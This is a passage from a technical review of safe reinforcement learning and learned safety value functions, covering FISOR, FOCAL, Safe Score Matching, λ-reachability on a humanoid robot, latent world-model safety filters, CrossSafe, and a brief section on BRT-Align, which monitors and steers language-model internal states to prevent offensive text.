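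π*(a|s) ∝ π_β(a|s) w(s, a), where

w = exp(α₁A_r) if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0

w = 0 if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) > 0

w = exp(−α₂A_h) if V_h(s) > 0

Zheng and colleagues set α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 5 for all benchmark tasks.

| State | Action | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| feasible | Q_h ≤ 0, A_r = 0.5 | 4.5 |
| feasible | Q_h ≤ 0, A_r = −0.5 | 0.22 |
| feasible | Q_h > 0, any A_r | 0 |
| infeasible | A_h = −0.5 | 12.2 |
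| infeasible | A_h = 0.5 | 0.08 |

Fixing α₁ is a simplification, because α₁ would have to vary from state to state to hold the divergence at ε in every state. With a fixed α₁, the policy departs further from the logged behavior in states where the advantages differ more between actions.

The implementation also caps the weights at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones. The second cap matters on the benchmark, where h is −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation, because an infeasible-state weight reaches 150 once A_h falls to about −1. An action with A_h = −1 therefore gets about the same weight as one with A_h = −10. An action with A_h = +1 gets a weight of 0.007.

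Inside the failure set, the two-valued h makes the weights the same for every action. No value can exceed 25, so the Bellman target is always 0.01 × 25 + 0.99 × 25 = 25. Every A_h is then 0 and every weight is 1, so the policy imitates the log. Whether it gets out of a violation depends on what the logged policies did there. Before an unavoidable violation, the values differ between actions and favour those that postpone it.

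### From noise to action

Many reinforcement learning policies output a Gaussian, which has a single mean action and a spread around it. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and half the logged drivers steered left (−1) and half right (+1). Steering straight (0) is infeasible (Q_h > 0). The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 38% of its actions lie within 0.5 of straight ahead. FISOR's target distribution often has gaps like the one between left and right here, because a weight of zero can remove the middle of a distribution.

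A diffusion policy can represent separate groups of actions. During training, the algorithm mixes each logged action a with random Gaussian noise z,

x_t = κ_t a + σ_t z

where t is the noise level. As t rises, κ_t shrinks until almost nothing of the action remains. A network z_θ receives x_t, the state and t, and learns to predict z. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. FISOR uses five steps. Ordinary training of this kind reproduces the behaviour policy.

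To obtain π* instead, FISOR multiplies each logged action's error by its weight:

loss = average of w(s, a) ‖z − z_θ(x_t, s, t)‖²

The proof that this works is short:

1. For a given noisy action x, the best prediction is the weighted average of all the noises that could have produced x.
2. Each action a contributes to this average in proportion to π_β(a|s) w(s, a), times the probability that noise turns a into x.
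3. The product π_β w is proportional to π*. The best prediction is therefore the same as after ordinary training on actions drawn from π* itself.

Giving a record a weight of 4.5 has the same effect as including it 4.5 times, and giving it a weight of 0 removes it. If steering left has A_r = 0.5 and steering right has A_r = −0.5, the policy steers left 95% of the time. The average clean action is −0.9 for a noisy action that either choice was equally likely to produce, so denoising moves the action left.

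The more common approach first trains a diffusion model on the logged data, then shifts each denoising step with the gradient of a second network, a time-dependent classifier. The classifier must predict from a partly denoised action how good the finished action will be, which is hard to learn and introduces further errors. Zheng and colleagues note that two earlier methods had used a weighted denoising loss, and they contribute a proof that this loss yields the weighted distribution exactly.

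The proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, and an exact reverse process. A weight of zero removes an unsafe action from the training data, but the loss does not penalise the network for generating it. In practice, the network may still generate unsafe actions that lie in a narrow gap between two groups of safe ones. States with weights near 150 also influence the shared network far more than ordinary feasible states do.

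FISOR therefore samples 16 actions at every step and executes the one with the lowest Q_h. If each sample independently had a 50% chance of being unsafe, all 16 would be unsafe at only one step in 65,536 on average. But choosing the lowest of 16 estimates favours actions whose Q_h is underestimated. Taking a minimum over untried actions has the same bias, though the errors may well be smaller here because the samples should resemble logged actions.

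The selection also does not depend on reward. Even when all 16 actions are safe, FISOR takes the safest, so the policy it executes is more cautious than π*. On CarPush1, a task in which a simulated car pushes a box past hazards, Zheng and colleagues found that sampling more candidate actions made the policy more conservative but hardly affected whether it met the cost limit.

### When the reward lies behind a forbidden step

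FISOR trains its reward critic, the networks V_r and Q_r, on the whole log, including actions that the policy may not take. Zheng and colleagues justify this with a lemma, according to which maximising A_r separately in each state also maximises the return. Its proof uses a standard identity:

return of π = return of the best unconstrained policy + discounted sum of A_r over the states and actions that π visits

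With exact values, A_r is at most zero. An unconstrained policy can pick an action with A_r = 0 in every state, which makes the sum zero and maximizes the return. Under a constraint, every permitted action in some states may have a negative A_r. The sum then depends on which states the policy visits, and choosing the permitted action with the highest A_r in each state can lead to states that make the sum lower than it could be.

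Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to a goal worth 10, but the last step crosses a forbidden strip. The robot can stop safely in front of the strip, where it earns nothing. The right path leads safely to a goal worth 5. Without discounting, the unconstrained reward critic gives Q_r = 10 for left and 5 for right. Both actions have Q_h ≤ 0 because the robot can avoid a violation after either. With α₁ = 3, the weight of left is e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million) times that of right. The robot therefore goes left, stops at the strip because crossing has zero weight, and earns 0, while the best safe policy earns 5.

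The lemma treats the reward objective and the safety constraint as separate implications. Each can hold on its own, but together they do not give the best safe policy. In the example, the robot loses reward but stays safe. In a learned system, the same flaw draws the policy towards the edge of the failure set, where a small error in Q_h can let the system enter it.

The problem arises only if the log contains the forbidden shortcut. Such shortcuts are probably common in the benchmark's logs, which contain many unsafe trajectories with high rewards. A policy that imitated whole logs averaged 3 to 11 times the permitted cost, depending on the suite.

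One repair would be to fit V_r only to logged actions with Q_h ≤ 0. V_r at the strip would then be 0, so left would be worth 0 and right 5. FISOR finishes learning the safety values before it needs V_r, so this would not bring back the instability of joint training. However, the reward critic would have less data to learn from, and errors in Q_h would affect it too. Zheng and colleagues report no experiment with such a critic, so it is hard to say how much reward FISOR loses on the benchmark.

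The online Lagrangian method of Yu and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the current policy's reward value. The joint value function of Rao and colleagues also avoids it, because the safety cap on an action's value lowers the value of the states that lead to that action.

### Results on 26 tasks

Zheng and colleagues trained FISOR on 26 tasks from the DSRL collection with a single set of hyperparameters. Nine tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium (cars that navigate among hazards, and robots with speed limits), eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym (balls, cars, drones and ants that run or circle) and nine from MetaDrive (driving in traffic). Each result is an average over three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run.

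The six other methods were behaviour cloning, which imitates the whole log; CDT, a sequence model that receives a target return and cost; BCQ-Lag, which uses a Lagrange multiplier; CPQ, which treats actions outside the log as unsafe; COptiDICE, which reweights the log's distribution of states and actions; and TREBI, a diffusion method with a classifier. Each middle cell gives the average normalised reward, then the average normalised cost.

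| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.35 / 6.05 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0 |
| CDT | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 | 8 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.38 / 11.38 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 | 0 |
| CPQ | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 13 |
| COptiDICE | 0.29 / 5.94 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 10.26 | 2 |
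| TREBI | 0.28 / 1.36 | 0.56 / 2.45 | 0.13 / 3.18 | 5 |
| FISOR | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 26 |

FISOR met the cost limit on every task. On 20 tasks it also had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit, although on seven of those it was the only method that did. Its reward was sometimes negligible. It scored −0.04 on the swimmer's speed-limit task, below the worst trajectory in the log, and −0.02 and 0.01 on the two button-pressing tasks. On CarRun, COptiDICE had both a higher reward than FISOR (0.92 against 0.73) and a lower cost (zero against 0.14).

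Zheng and colleagues formulate a hard constraint, but in the benchmark a policy counts as safe if its mean total cost per episode is at most 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two suites. This is a soft constraint, because a policy can meet it and still have violations. FISOR's average normalised costs correspond to total costs of 3.5, 0.5 and 1.25 per episode in the three suites, and its total cost was 8.9 on CarPush2, a harder version of the box-pushing task. Its mean cost rounded to zero on only seven of the 26 tasks.

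They offer two explanations for the remaining violations. The values are only near-optimal estimates from limited data, and the constraint on Q_h applies only to states in the log. If the policy reaches states outside the log, training has not restricted its actions there.

The competing methods had to aim at a cost limit, which was difficult to choose. Zheng and colleagues retrained them with three different limits in three environments. Most were highly sensitive to the choice, and in some cases a stricter limit led to a higher final cost.

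They also adapted Yu and colleagues' online method to logged data by adding a term that keeps its actions close to the logged ones. Despite careful tuning, it had average costs of 2.31, 17.13 and 0.27 on the three suites, with slightly negative average rewards on all three. This supports learning the values before the policy. But the adapted method also lacked the diffusion policy and the choice among 16 candidates, so the order of training may explain only part of the difference.

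### Removing parts of the policy

Zheng and colleagues tested two variants of their method on the six car navigation tasks, each with one component removed. The first set all weights in infeasible states to zero, and the second replaced the diffusion policy with a Gaussian policy. The table shows normalised costs.

| Task | FISOR | No training in infeasible states | Gaussian policy |
|---|---|---|---|
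| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 0.72 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 1.73 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.21 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 4.45 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 2.71 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 2.82 |

Each variant exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. Omitting training in infeasible states could raise costs this much only if the policy often entered those states. This is plausible because setting h = 25 for violations makes the learned V_h label many states infeasible even when they have safe actions.

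However, the experiment does not isolate the benefit of minimising risk. With all weights in infeasible states set to 0, the network learns nothing about those states and its actions there are arbitrary. Setting those weights to 1, so that the network imitates the logged actions, would have been a better comparison, particularly because FISOR's own weights equal 1 inside the failure set.

The Gaussian results agree with the example of the obstacle ahead, where a single mean between two safe actions is unsafe. The table omits rewards, so it is unclear whether the Gaussian policy gained any reward by violating the constraint. Zheng and colleagues believe FISOR stayed within the limit with a tenth of the data because it trains in separate stages.

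The weights can also be used without rewards. To test imitation learning on three driving tasks, Zheng and colleagues kept only logged trajectories with high returns, both safe and unsafe, and deleted the reward labels. In feasible states, they gave safe actions a weight of 1 and unsafe actions a weight of 0. The resulting policy imitated the expert driving while avoiding its unsafe outcomes, and did better than behaviour cloning with a fixed or an adaptive penalty on cost.

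### Following the critic's gradient

Exponential weights magnify errors in the value estimates. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* derives the size of this effect for normally distributed errors in the advantage. With α₁ = 3, an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives the weight a standard deviation of 79% of its correct value. At an error of 0.5, this rises to about nine times the correct value, and a few actions with overestimated advantages can dominate training. FISOR caps its weights, which limits this effect but gives all actions at the cap the same weight.

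The method in that paper, FOCAL, keeps FISOR's safety values and its division into feasible and infeasible states, but replaces the weights with gradients. For a logged action a and the policy's version of it, â, the training minimises

‖a − â‖² − λ_r Q_r(s, â) if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0

‖a − â‖² + λ_h Q_h(s, â) if V_h(s) > 0 and Q_h(s, a) > 0

It ignores all other records, including unsafe actions in feasible states. The squared term keeps â near the logged action, and the second term moves it towards higher reward or lower risk. The variance of this update grows at most in proportion to the variance of the value error, rather than exponentially. The bound also contains a factor that depends on the network and may be large.

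Moving away from logged actions has a drawback that FISOR's weights avoid. At the minimum of the first expression, â equals a plus λ_r/2 times the gradient of Q_r. If the logged action lies on the safety boundary, the reward gradient can push â across it. The paper bounds how far Q_h can rise above zero in this way for training targets, but not for the trained policy's actions. FOCAL also evaluates both critics at actions outside the log, where less data supports their estimates.

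FOCAL's policy is a conditional variational autoencoder. In training, one network compresses each logged action into a short random code, and another reconstructs the action from the code and the state. To act, the policy draws a code and decodes it in one pass, with no denoising steps. The spread of the codes is 1 where V_h = −1 and shrinks to 0.1 as V_h approaches zero, so the policy produces only its most typical actions near danger. FOCAL draws several candidate actions (16 in the ablation of this spread) and takes the one with the highest Q_r among those with Q_h ≤ 0. If no candidate meets that condition, it takes the one with the lowest Q_h.

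Typical actions are not necessarily safe. On DroneRun, where a drone has to fly fast within a speed limit, reducing a fixed spread from 1 to 0.1 raised the normalised cost from 0.80 to 1.33. The variable spread gave the lowest cost, 0.58. Only the variable spread and the fixed spread of 1 met the cost limit.

FOCAL and FISOR both met the limits on all 26 tasks in the comparison. The comparison replaces the two pushing tasks in Zheng and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium set with tasks that limit the speed of a hopper and a walker.

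| Suite | FISOR reward / cost | FOCAL reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on 16 of the tasks. More than half of its advantage in Safety-Gymnasium comes from the hopper, where FOCAL scored 0.83 and FISOR scored 0.14. In the driving tasks, FOCAL had almost three times FISOR's cost and no more reward.

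Some training runs were also unsafe even though the average cost was below the limit. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's mean cost over three runs was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, which is possible only if one run had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit. FISOR's mean of 0.83 and standard deviation of 0.57 on CarGoal1 likewise imply that at least one run exceeded the limit.

To test the new training rule, the researchers put capped exponential weights back into FOCAL on two tasks. The cost then fluctuated more during training and exceeded the limit several times, while the version with gradients stayed below it. FOCAL is also faster than FISOR, taking 1.43 seconds to simulate 1,000 steps of the walker, including choosing actions, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

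FOCAL's reward critic, like FISOR's, learns from the whole log without the constraint, so at the fork it would also send the robot left. The FOCAL paper reports that its Q_h classifies some unsafe actions as safe during action selection, and it claims no guarantee for individual states.

### Training a diffusion policy online

A log limits both methods to behaviour that someone has already recorded. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, train a diffusion policy online instead, in a simulator with deterministic transitions. Their target has the same division as FISOR's, but without the behaviour policy:

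π*(a|s) ∝ exp(α_r Q_r^π(s, a)) if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0

π*(a|s) = 0 if V_h(s) ≤ 0 and Q_h(s, a) > 0

π*(a|s) ∝ exp(−β Q_h(s, a)) if V_h(s) > 0

SSM starts with random behaviour, so it can't reweight expert records. Instead, it uses the gradient of the target's logarithm, which gives the direction in which to change an action. This gradient is α_r∇Q_r for a safe action in a feasible state and −β∇Q_h for any action in an infeasible state. For an unsafe action in a feasible state, the target has no gradient, and the implementation pushes the action towards lower Q_h. The diffusion network learns these directions by regression, and each of its five denoising steps then moves the action along them.

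Unlike FISOR's weighted loss, this procedure does not reproduce its target exactly, even in theory. The correct direction for a partly denoised action depends on all the clean actions that could have produced it, and has no simple formula because of the sharp cut-off at Q_h = 0. Li and colleagues instead use the direction for clean actions at every noise level, and acknowledge that this only aligns the denoising with the target.

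The reward critic instead evaluates the current policy π, drawing next actions from it. At the fork, once the policy has learned to stop in front of the strip, Q_r^π for going left falls to 0 and the robot has reason to go right. This fixes the flaw in FISOR's lemma, although the policy and the critic again change together during training. Li and colleagues describe the target as one step of policy improvement rather than an exact solution to the whole control problem.

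SSM estimates V_h by taking the minimum of Q_h over eight actions, one from the policy and seven random variations of it. This minimum can't be lower than the minimum over all actions, so for a given Q_h this test errs on the side of caution. Li and colleagues prove that if Q_h is known to be accurate within some error e, requiring Q_h ≤ −e rules out all unsafe actions. However, they used a margin of zero, and they note that such an error bound is hard to obtain.

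They compared SSM with online methods on three control tasks: a drone that follows a circle within a narrow height band, a drone with nine state variables that has to reach a fixed position, and an F-16 that has to settle at low altitude. SSM tracked the circle most accurately, ended closest to the fixed position, and settled the F-16 most often. On the last two tasks, its predictions that a starting state was safe were also the most reliable. On the circle task, SSM classified the fewest starting states as safe, and RESPO, the method of Ganai and colleagues, was more reliable and less restrictive.

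Another test shows the benefit of a diffusion policy. A drone has to fly around obstacles placed symmetrically ahead of it, and with the SSM policy it sometimes passes on the left and sometimes on the right from almost the same starting point.

In two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the cost is the number of steps above a speed limit, and it may average at most 25 per episode. CAL and ALGD are both Lagrangian methods, and ALGD uses a diffusion policy. Each cell gives the mean reward and cost over five training runs.

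| Method | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| RESPO | 37 / 8.4 | 2,323 / 8.4 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 75 / 14.5 | 5,014 / 391.7 |
| CAL | 31 / 27.9 | 2,631 / 28.3 |
| ALGD | 49 / 6.5 | 2,695 / 42.0 |
| SSM | 45 / 0.5 | 2,754 / 0.0 |

SSM had the lowest cost on both tasks and used a tenth of RESPO's training steps. ALGD's cost of 42.0 on HalfCheetah suggests that a diffusion policy alone does not ensure safety. The HalfCheetah average for Yu and colleagues' method is misleading because two of its five runs broke the speed limit at almost every step. SSM's figures come from a different version of the denoising target from the one used in the control tasks, so the two sets of experiments do not test quite the same algorithm.

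Li and colleagues discuss FISOR as the closest earlier work but do not include it in their experiments. A fair comparison would be difficult because SSM collects its own data, while FISOR learns from a fixed log. SSM also violates constraints while it learns, and on the two speed-limit tasks its cost peaked within the first 100,000 steps. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but would rule out the same training on most physical systems.

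## Learning in high-dimensional systems

Methods that learn from samples need no grid, so they can run on systems with dozens or hundreds of input dimensions. There is much less evidence that the feasible sets they learn on such systems are accurate.

### What the dimension figures measure

The learned value functions in the table of Ganai and colleagues take far more inputs than the six state variables that grid methods can handle in practice. Fisac and colleagues used 18 state variables, RESPO used 76 observation dimensions, and Yu and colleagues used 112. The 76 and 112 dimensions include lidar readings, which indicate how close objects are in many directions. The racing system SAGE reduces a camera image and the car's speed to 40 numbers. The networks of a four-legged robot in the same table receive four colour images of 90 by 160 pixels, or 172,800 numbers.

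These figures count inputs and do not measure difficulty. A robot among a few hazards may have a hundred lidar readings, but its own position and the hazards' positions determine all of them.

On large systems, researchers mostly measured returns, costs and violation rates. They had no exact solutions for these systems, so they could compare a learned set with the true one only on small systems such as the double integrator. A low violation rate doesn't show that the learned set is accurate. If the policy stays far from every hazard, it never reaches the states where a value with the wrong sign would matter. A value function that labels far too many states as unsafe also produces few violations.

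Even a high share of correctly classified states can be misleading. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) studied a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables that has to avoid a pillar for one second. The failure set fills 3.1% of the state space, and a statistical check confirmed a safe set covering 93.7%, with at most 0.1% of its states unsafe. So in at most about 3.3% of the states, the quadrotor has not yet failed but can no longer avoid the pillar. The function V = h, which ignores the dynamics, would therefore classify at least 96.7% of the states correctly.

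### How errors arise and spread

Few samples lie near the boundary of the feasible set, where the value function changes sign, because a safe policy keeps away from it and a reckless one crosses it within a few steps. Samples are also sparse overall. RESPO's 9 million training steps in 76 dimensions are equivalent in number to a grid with 1.2 points per axis, so the network has to generalise almost everywhere. Designers can deliberately collect more dangerous samples, for example by pushing a robot during training, but the learned set then depends on which dangers they thought of.

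A second source of error is bootstrapping, which means computing the target for one state from the current estimate at the next. Any error in that estimate spreads to earlier states on the trajectory, and the maximum with h raises estimates below h to h but leaves higher ones unchanged. Suppose a robot stands still at h = −1 forever, so its true value is −1. If the estimate for the next state has a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each update, and γ = 0.99, the learned value settles at about −0.83.

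The minimum over actions has the opposite effect because it favours actions whose danger the network underestimates. An algorithm with both a maximum and a minimum in its update can therefore err in either direction, and the usual remedies conflict. FISOR trains two networks and uses the higher output to avoid classifying a state as safe when failure is unavoidable from it. A method for humanoid robots described below uses the lower of two outputs to stop false alarms from persisting. It evaluates a fixed policy, so its update contains no minimum over actions.

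Discounting can give the safety value the wrong sign, so that a state looks safe even though a violation lies ahead. At γ = 0.99, this can happen when the violation is more than 69 steps away, which is only 1.4 seconds for a robot that acts 50 times per second. Raising γ extends this limit, but doing so is riskier in a large system, where approximation errors are likely to be larger.

The network can also forget what it learned about a hazard. Once the policy avoids the hazard, new data contain few samples from near it, and training on other samples can change the network's output there. A table would not have this problem, since updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. Learning from a fixed dataset avoids this cause of forgetting, because the old samples from near the hazard stay in the training data.

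### Looking further ahead on a humanoid

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, reduce the reliance on bootstrapping by looking many steps ahead along a recorded trajectory. For each state s_t, the algorithm draws a random number of steps n and uses the target

y = max{ h(s_t), h(s_{t+1}), …, h(s_{t+n−1}), b }

The look-ahead length n equals k with probability (1 − λ)λ^(k−1), so it averages 1/(1 − λ) steps, or 100 for λ = 0.99. The last entry b is the learned value V(s_{t+n}) with probability δ^n. Otherwise b is below every possible h and doesn't affect the maximum. With λ = 0 the look-ahead is always one step, and as λ approaches 1 the target approaches the largest h in the rest of the trajectory.

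The update is a contraction because the learned value enters only some of the time. If two guesses differ by at most D, the next round reduces the difference to at most D times the average of δ^n, which is

δ(1 − λ)/(1 − λδ)

For λ = δ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.50, compared with 0.99 for the discounted safety Bellman equation with γ = 0.99. Shrinking an initial error by a factor of 10,000 therefore takes 14 rounds instead of 917.

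Chen and colleagues prove that the solution never lies above the true value and approaches it as λ goes to 1, even if δ stays fixed. At λ = 0.99 some optimism remains. In the earlier example, where h = −1 until a certain violation of size 1 at step k, solving their equation with λ = δ = 0.99 gives

V = −1 + 2(1 + 0.01k) × 0.99^k

This turns negative at k = 167, so the method detects the violation more than twice as far ahead as the discounted equation with γ = 0.99. The calculation assumes trajectories of unlimited length, but the implementation looks at most 200 steps ahead and stops at the end of a recording.

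They tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained a walking policy in simulation, then recorded the robot while disturbances pushed it off balance or balls flew at it, and learned V_h^π for that policy. The simulated robot had 37 joints, and the value function took 123 inputs on flat ground, 129 with balls and 310 on rough ground, 187 of which described the terrain's height. For balance, h is positive if the robot's base drops below 20 cm or tilts more than 45 degrees. They also applied a value function trained in simulation to recordings of the physical robot.

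The next table shows, for each method, the share of states preceding a violation that it misclassified as safe. The direct fit is a regression on the largest h in the rest of each recorded run.

| Test | λ-reachability (λ = 0.99) | One-step discounted update | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.2% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 6.5% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 6.1% | 60.5% | 2.1% |
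| Flat ground, real robot | 20.3% | 45.2% | 19.9% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 30.5% | 72.2% | 23.2% |

In simulation, λ-reachability also gave at least 98% of the longest possible warning time on each task, compared with about 22% for the one-step update. On the real robot, λ-reachability and the direct fit did worse on both measures than in simulation. The one-step update did worse with thrown balls but better on flat ground, where it gave 62% of the longest possible warning time, compared with 81% for λ-reachability. In the flat-ground test, a shorter look-ahead with λ = 0.5 missed 18.8% of the states before a violation, slightly fewer than λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the distant future hard to predict.

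The simulated comparison probably reflects speed of learning more than final accuracy. The one-step method trained for only 2,000 steps. It took the next state's value from a copy of the network that moved 5% of the way towards the current network every ten steps, which amounts to about ten full replacements over the run. One-step updates carry information back roughly one time step per replacement, so the method had little chance to learn about a fall 50 steps ahead.

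On the real robot, λ-reachability also had loss terms that the one-step method lacked. The version with λ = 0 missed 31.8% of the states on flat ground and 54.0% with balls, so about half of the improvement over the one-step method came from something other than the longer look-ahead.

The direct fit did best in every row, but it needs complete runs, which Chen and colleagues consider impractical in general. All methods learned from finite recordings, and the labels are based on the assumption that a robot that is safe at the end of a recording stays safe.

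The learned function also describes only one walking policy. A better policy may recover from a state where this one falls, so the tests do not measure the largest feasible set. The same target also cannot simply replace the one for V_h*, because the recorded steps include the old policy's mistakes, and the largest h among them may be higher than the largest h under the safest policy.

### When one reading fits two states

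The input to a value function must determine what can happen next, which camera images often do not. A common approach is to train a latent world model, which compresses observations into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how this state changes with each action. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) builds a safety filter on such a model, on the premise that the model turns a partly observed problem into an ordinary Markov decision process. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), the method trains a classifier on labelled observations to provide the constraint function, then learns the safety value by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The sign of V therefore applies to the trajectories that the model predicts, which may differ from the real ones.

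Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested the premise on a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. One safety filter used a colour camera, and the other also used an infrared camera. Over 20 trials, the arm always lifted the pan in time when the filter used both cameras, but failed to in 85% of them when it used only the colour camera.

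Ordinary accuracy hid much of this problem. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect overheating from the encoded images. With colour images it was right 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe images, was only 63%, and guessing would give 50%. They also estimated that colour images remove 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, while infrared images remove 80%.

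In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour image shows a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once. This experiment tested predicted failure probabilities instead of a learned safety value, but a safety value would have the same difficulty.

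Suppose tilting has a Q_h of +1 with a full bottle and −2 with an empty one, and half the bottles in the training data are full. The images are identical, so a network trained by least squares outputs the average, −0.5. The filter then permits tilting, and every full bottle spills. A stricter cutoff would prevent the spills, but it would also stop the robot from tilting empty bottles. The same error occurs in the averaged recursion for random transitions, except that here the uncertainty is about the present state.

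Kim and colleagues propose using the extra sensor only during training, so that the encoder learns to pick up visible signs of heat. They also propose setting the filter's threshold according to how well the model predicts failures. Both measures made the robot safer but more cautious. One could also take the worst value over all real states that a latent state could represent. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which applies safety value functions to AI agents, mentions this option but uses a single estimated state for simplicity.

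### One filter for several robots

Some latent safety filters share one value function among several tasks or robots. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) conditions the filter on language, and *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) conditions it on the robot's body. The five simulated robots in *CrossSafe* each have two arms, with six or seven joints per arm. The same hand movement can move the elbows differently on each robot, so an action that is safe for one may make another hit an obstacle.

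CrossSafe represents a robot with one vector for each moving link, which includes the link's position and velocity. A pretrained network encodes images and depth measurements of the scene. CrossSafe then updates each link's vector with information about nearby objects, weighted by their distance and direction. The critic computes a danger score for each link and combines the scores with a smooth version of the maximum. The same network can therefore handle arms with different numbers of joints.

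In each test, the planner did not account for a drink carton in its path. Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters, each on four of the robots, and tested each filter on all five robots. For comparison, they also trained filters on a single robot.

| Filter | Episodes with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 32.2% |
| Trained on four robots, tested on the same four | 39.8% ± 3.8 | 23.7% |
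| Trained on four robots, tested on the fifth | 49.8% ± 8.3 | 29.4% |
| Trained on one robot, tested on the same one | 37.6% ± 21.3 | 18.7% |
| Trained on one robot, tested on the other four | 54.4% ± 8.2 | 27.0% |

Some of what the filter learned thus carries over to a robot it did not train on, though not reliably. On one of the five robots, the filter trained on the other four raised the collision rate from 51.6% to 56.0%. The geometric additions to the network had little effect on average. Without them, the collision rates were 38.3% on the training robots and 51.5% on the new one, and the differences from the full version were well within the variation between filters. The additions seemed to help most on the only robot with seven joints per arm, where the full version lowered the collision rate and all three reduced versions raised it.

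With an exact value function, a filter that checks every action would prevent all collisions from starting states where a collision is avoidable. The constraint function encloses the robot in spheres and the obstacle in a box, so it should register a violation no later than actual contact. The remaining collision rate of 39.8% therefore means that the learned critic or the learned safe policy often failed, unless many episodes started in states where a collision was unavoidable.

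Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their filter's collision rates remain relatively high and that it has no formal guarantee. Discounting may be one reason for the collisions. They used γ = 0.9 at 25 steps per second, so an inevitable collision as deep as the current margin looks safe when it is seven steps, or 0.28 seconds, away. The filter is also too slow for a real robot at that rate, since one evaluation took 73 milliseconds and a control step lasts 40.

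### Values over a language model's internal states

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) treats text generation as a dynamical system whose state is the vector that the language model's 20th layer computes for the latest token. A separate classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and h is this probability minus 0.5. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the transitions are deterministic, and the discounted safety Bellman equation applies without a minimum over actions.

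BRT-Align learns a value that predicts how offensive a language model's text will become if nobody intervenes. If the value reaches zero, a monitor can stop the model before the offensive words appear. Alternatively, BRT-Align can try small random changes to the model's internal state and apply the one that gives the lowest value.

Karnik and Bansal tested five open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters. On held-out prompts from the dataset used for training, their monitor detected unsafe completions more accurately than two earlier methods. But the tweet classifier labeled both the training and test data, so the result shows that the internal state helps predict the classifier's labels, not necessarily harm.

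The value also differs from V_h* because it describes the model without steering, so a positive value does not imply that steering can no longer keep the text safe. The state is incomplete because the next token depends on stored information about all earlier tokens, while the value function receives only the latest token's numbers. Two texts with similar numbers could continue differently. When BRT-Align changes the internal state, it may produce numbers that never occurred in the training data, and the data would not support the learned value there.

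### What a model of the system adds

Engineers who know the equations of motion can train a network without using a grid or waiting for the system to visit dangerous states. Feng and colleagues build on DeepReach, which samples random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality, and trains the network to reduce this residual. The method needs no discount factor because it works backwards from a known end condition.

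But a small average residual does not guarantee a correct value. For example, V = h satisfies the inequality exactly at every state where some action keeps h from rising. In one of Feng and colleagues' tasks, a simulated racing car with seven state variables, DeepReach converged to h and learned nothing about which states make failure unavoidable.

Their remedy uses model predictive control, which chooses actions by simulating many possible futures:

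1. From a random state, simulate 100 control sequences and keep the one with the lowest maximum of h. Repeat this ten times with variations on the best sequence so far. The final maximum becomes a label for the state, and later states on the same trajectory get labels too.
2. Fit the network to these labels.
3. Train on the labels and the residual together, starting with short time horizons and gradually lengthening them. Compute new labels along the way, using the learned value at the end of each simulation.
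4. Fine-tune with a much larger penalty for calling a state safe when the simulation ends in failure.

A label from a complete simulation is conservative. It comes from a control sequence that the system could carry out, so it cannot be lower than the true value, except through time-step error.

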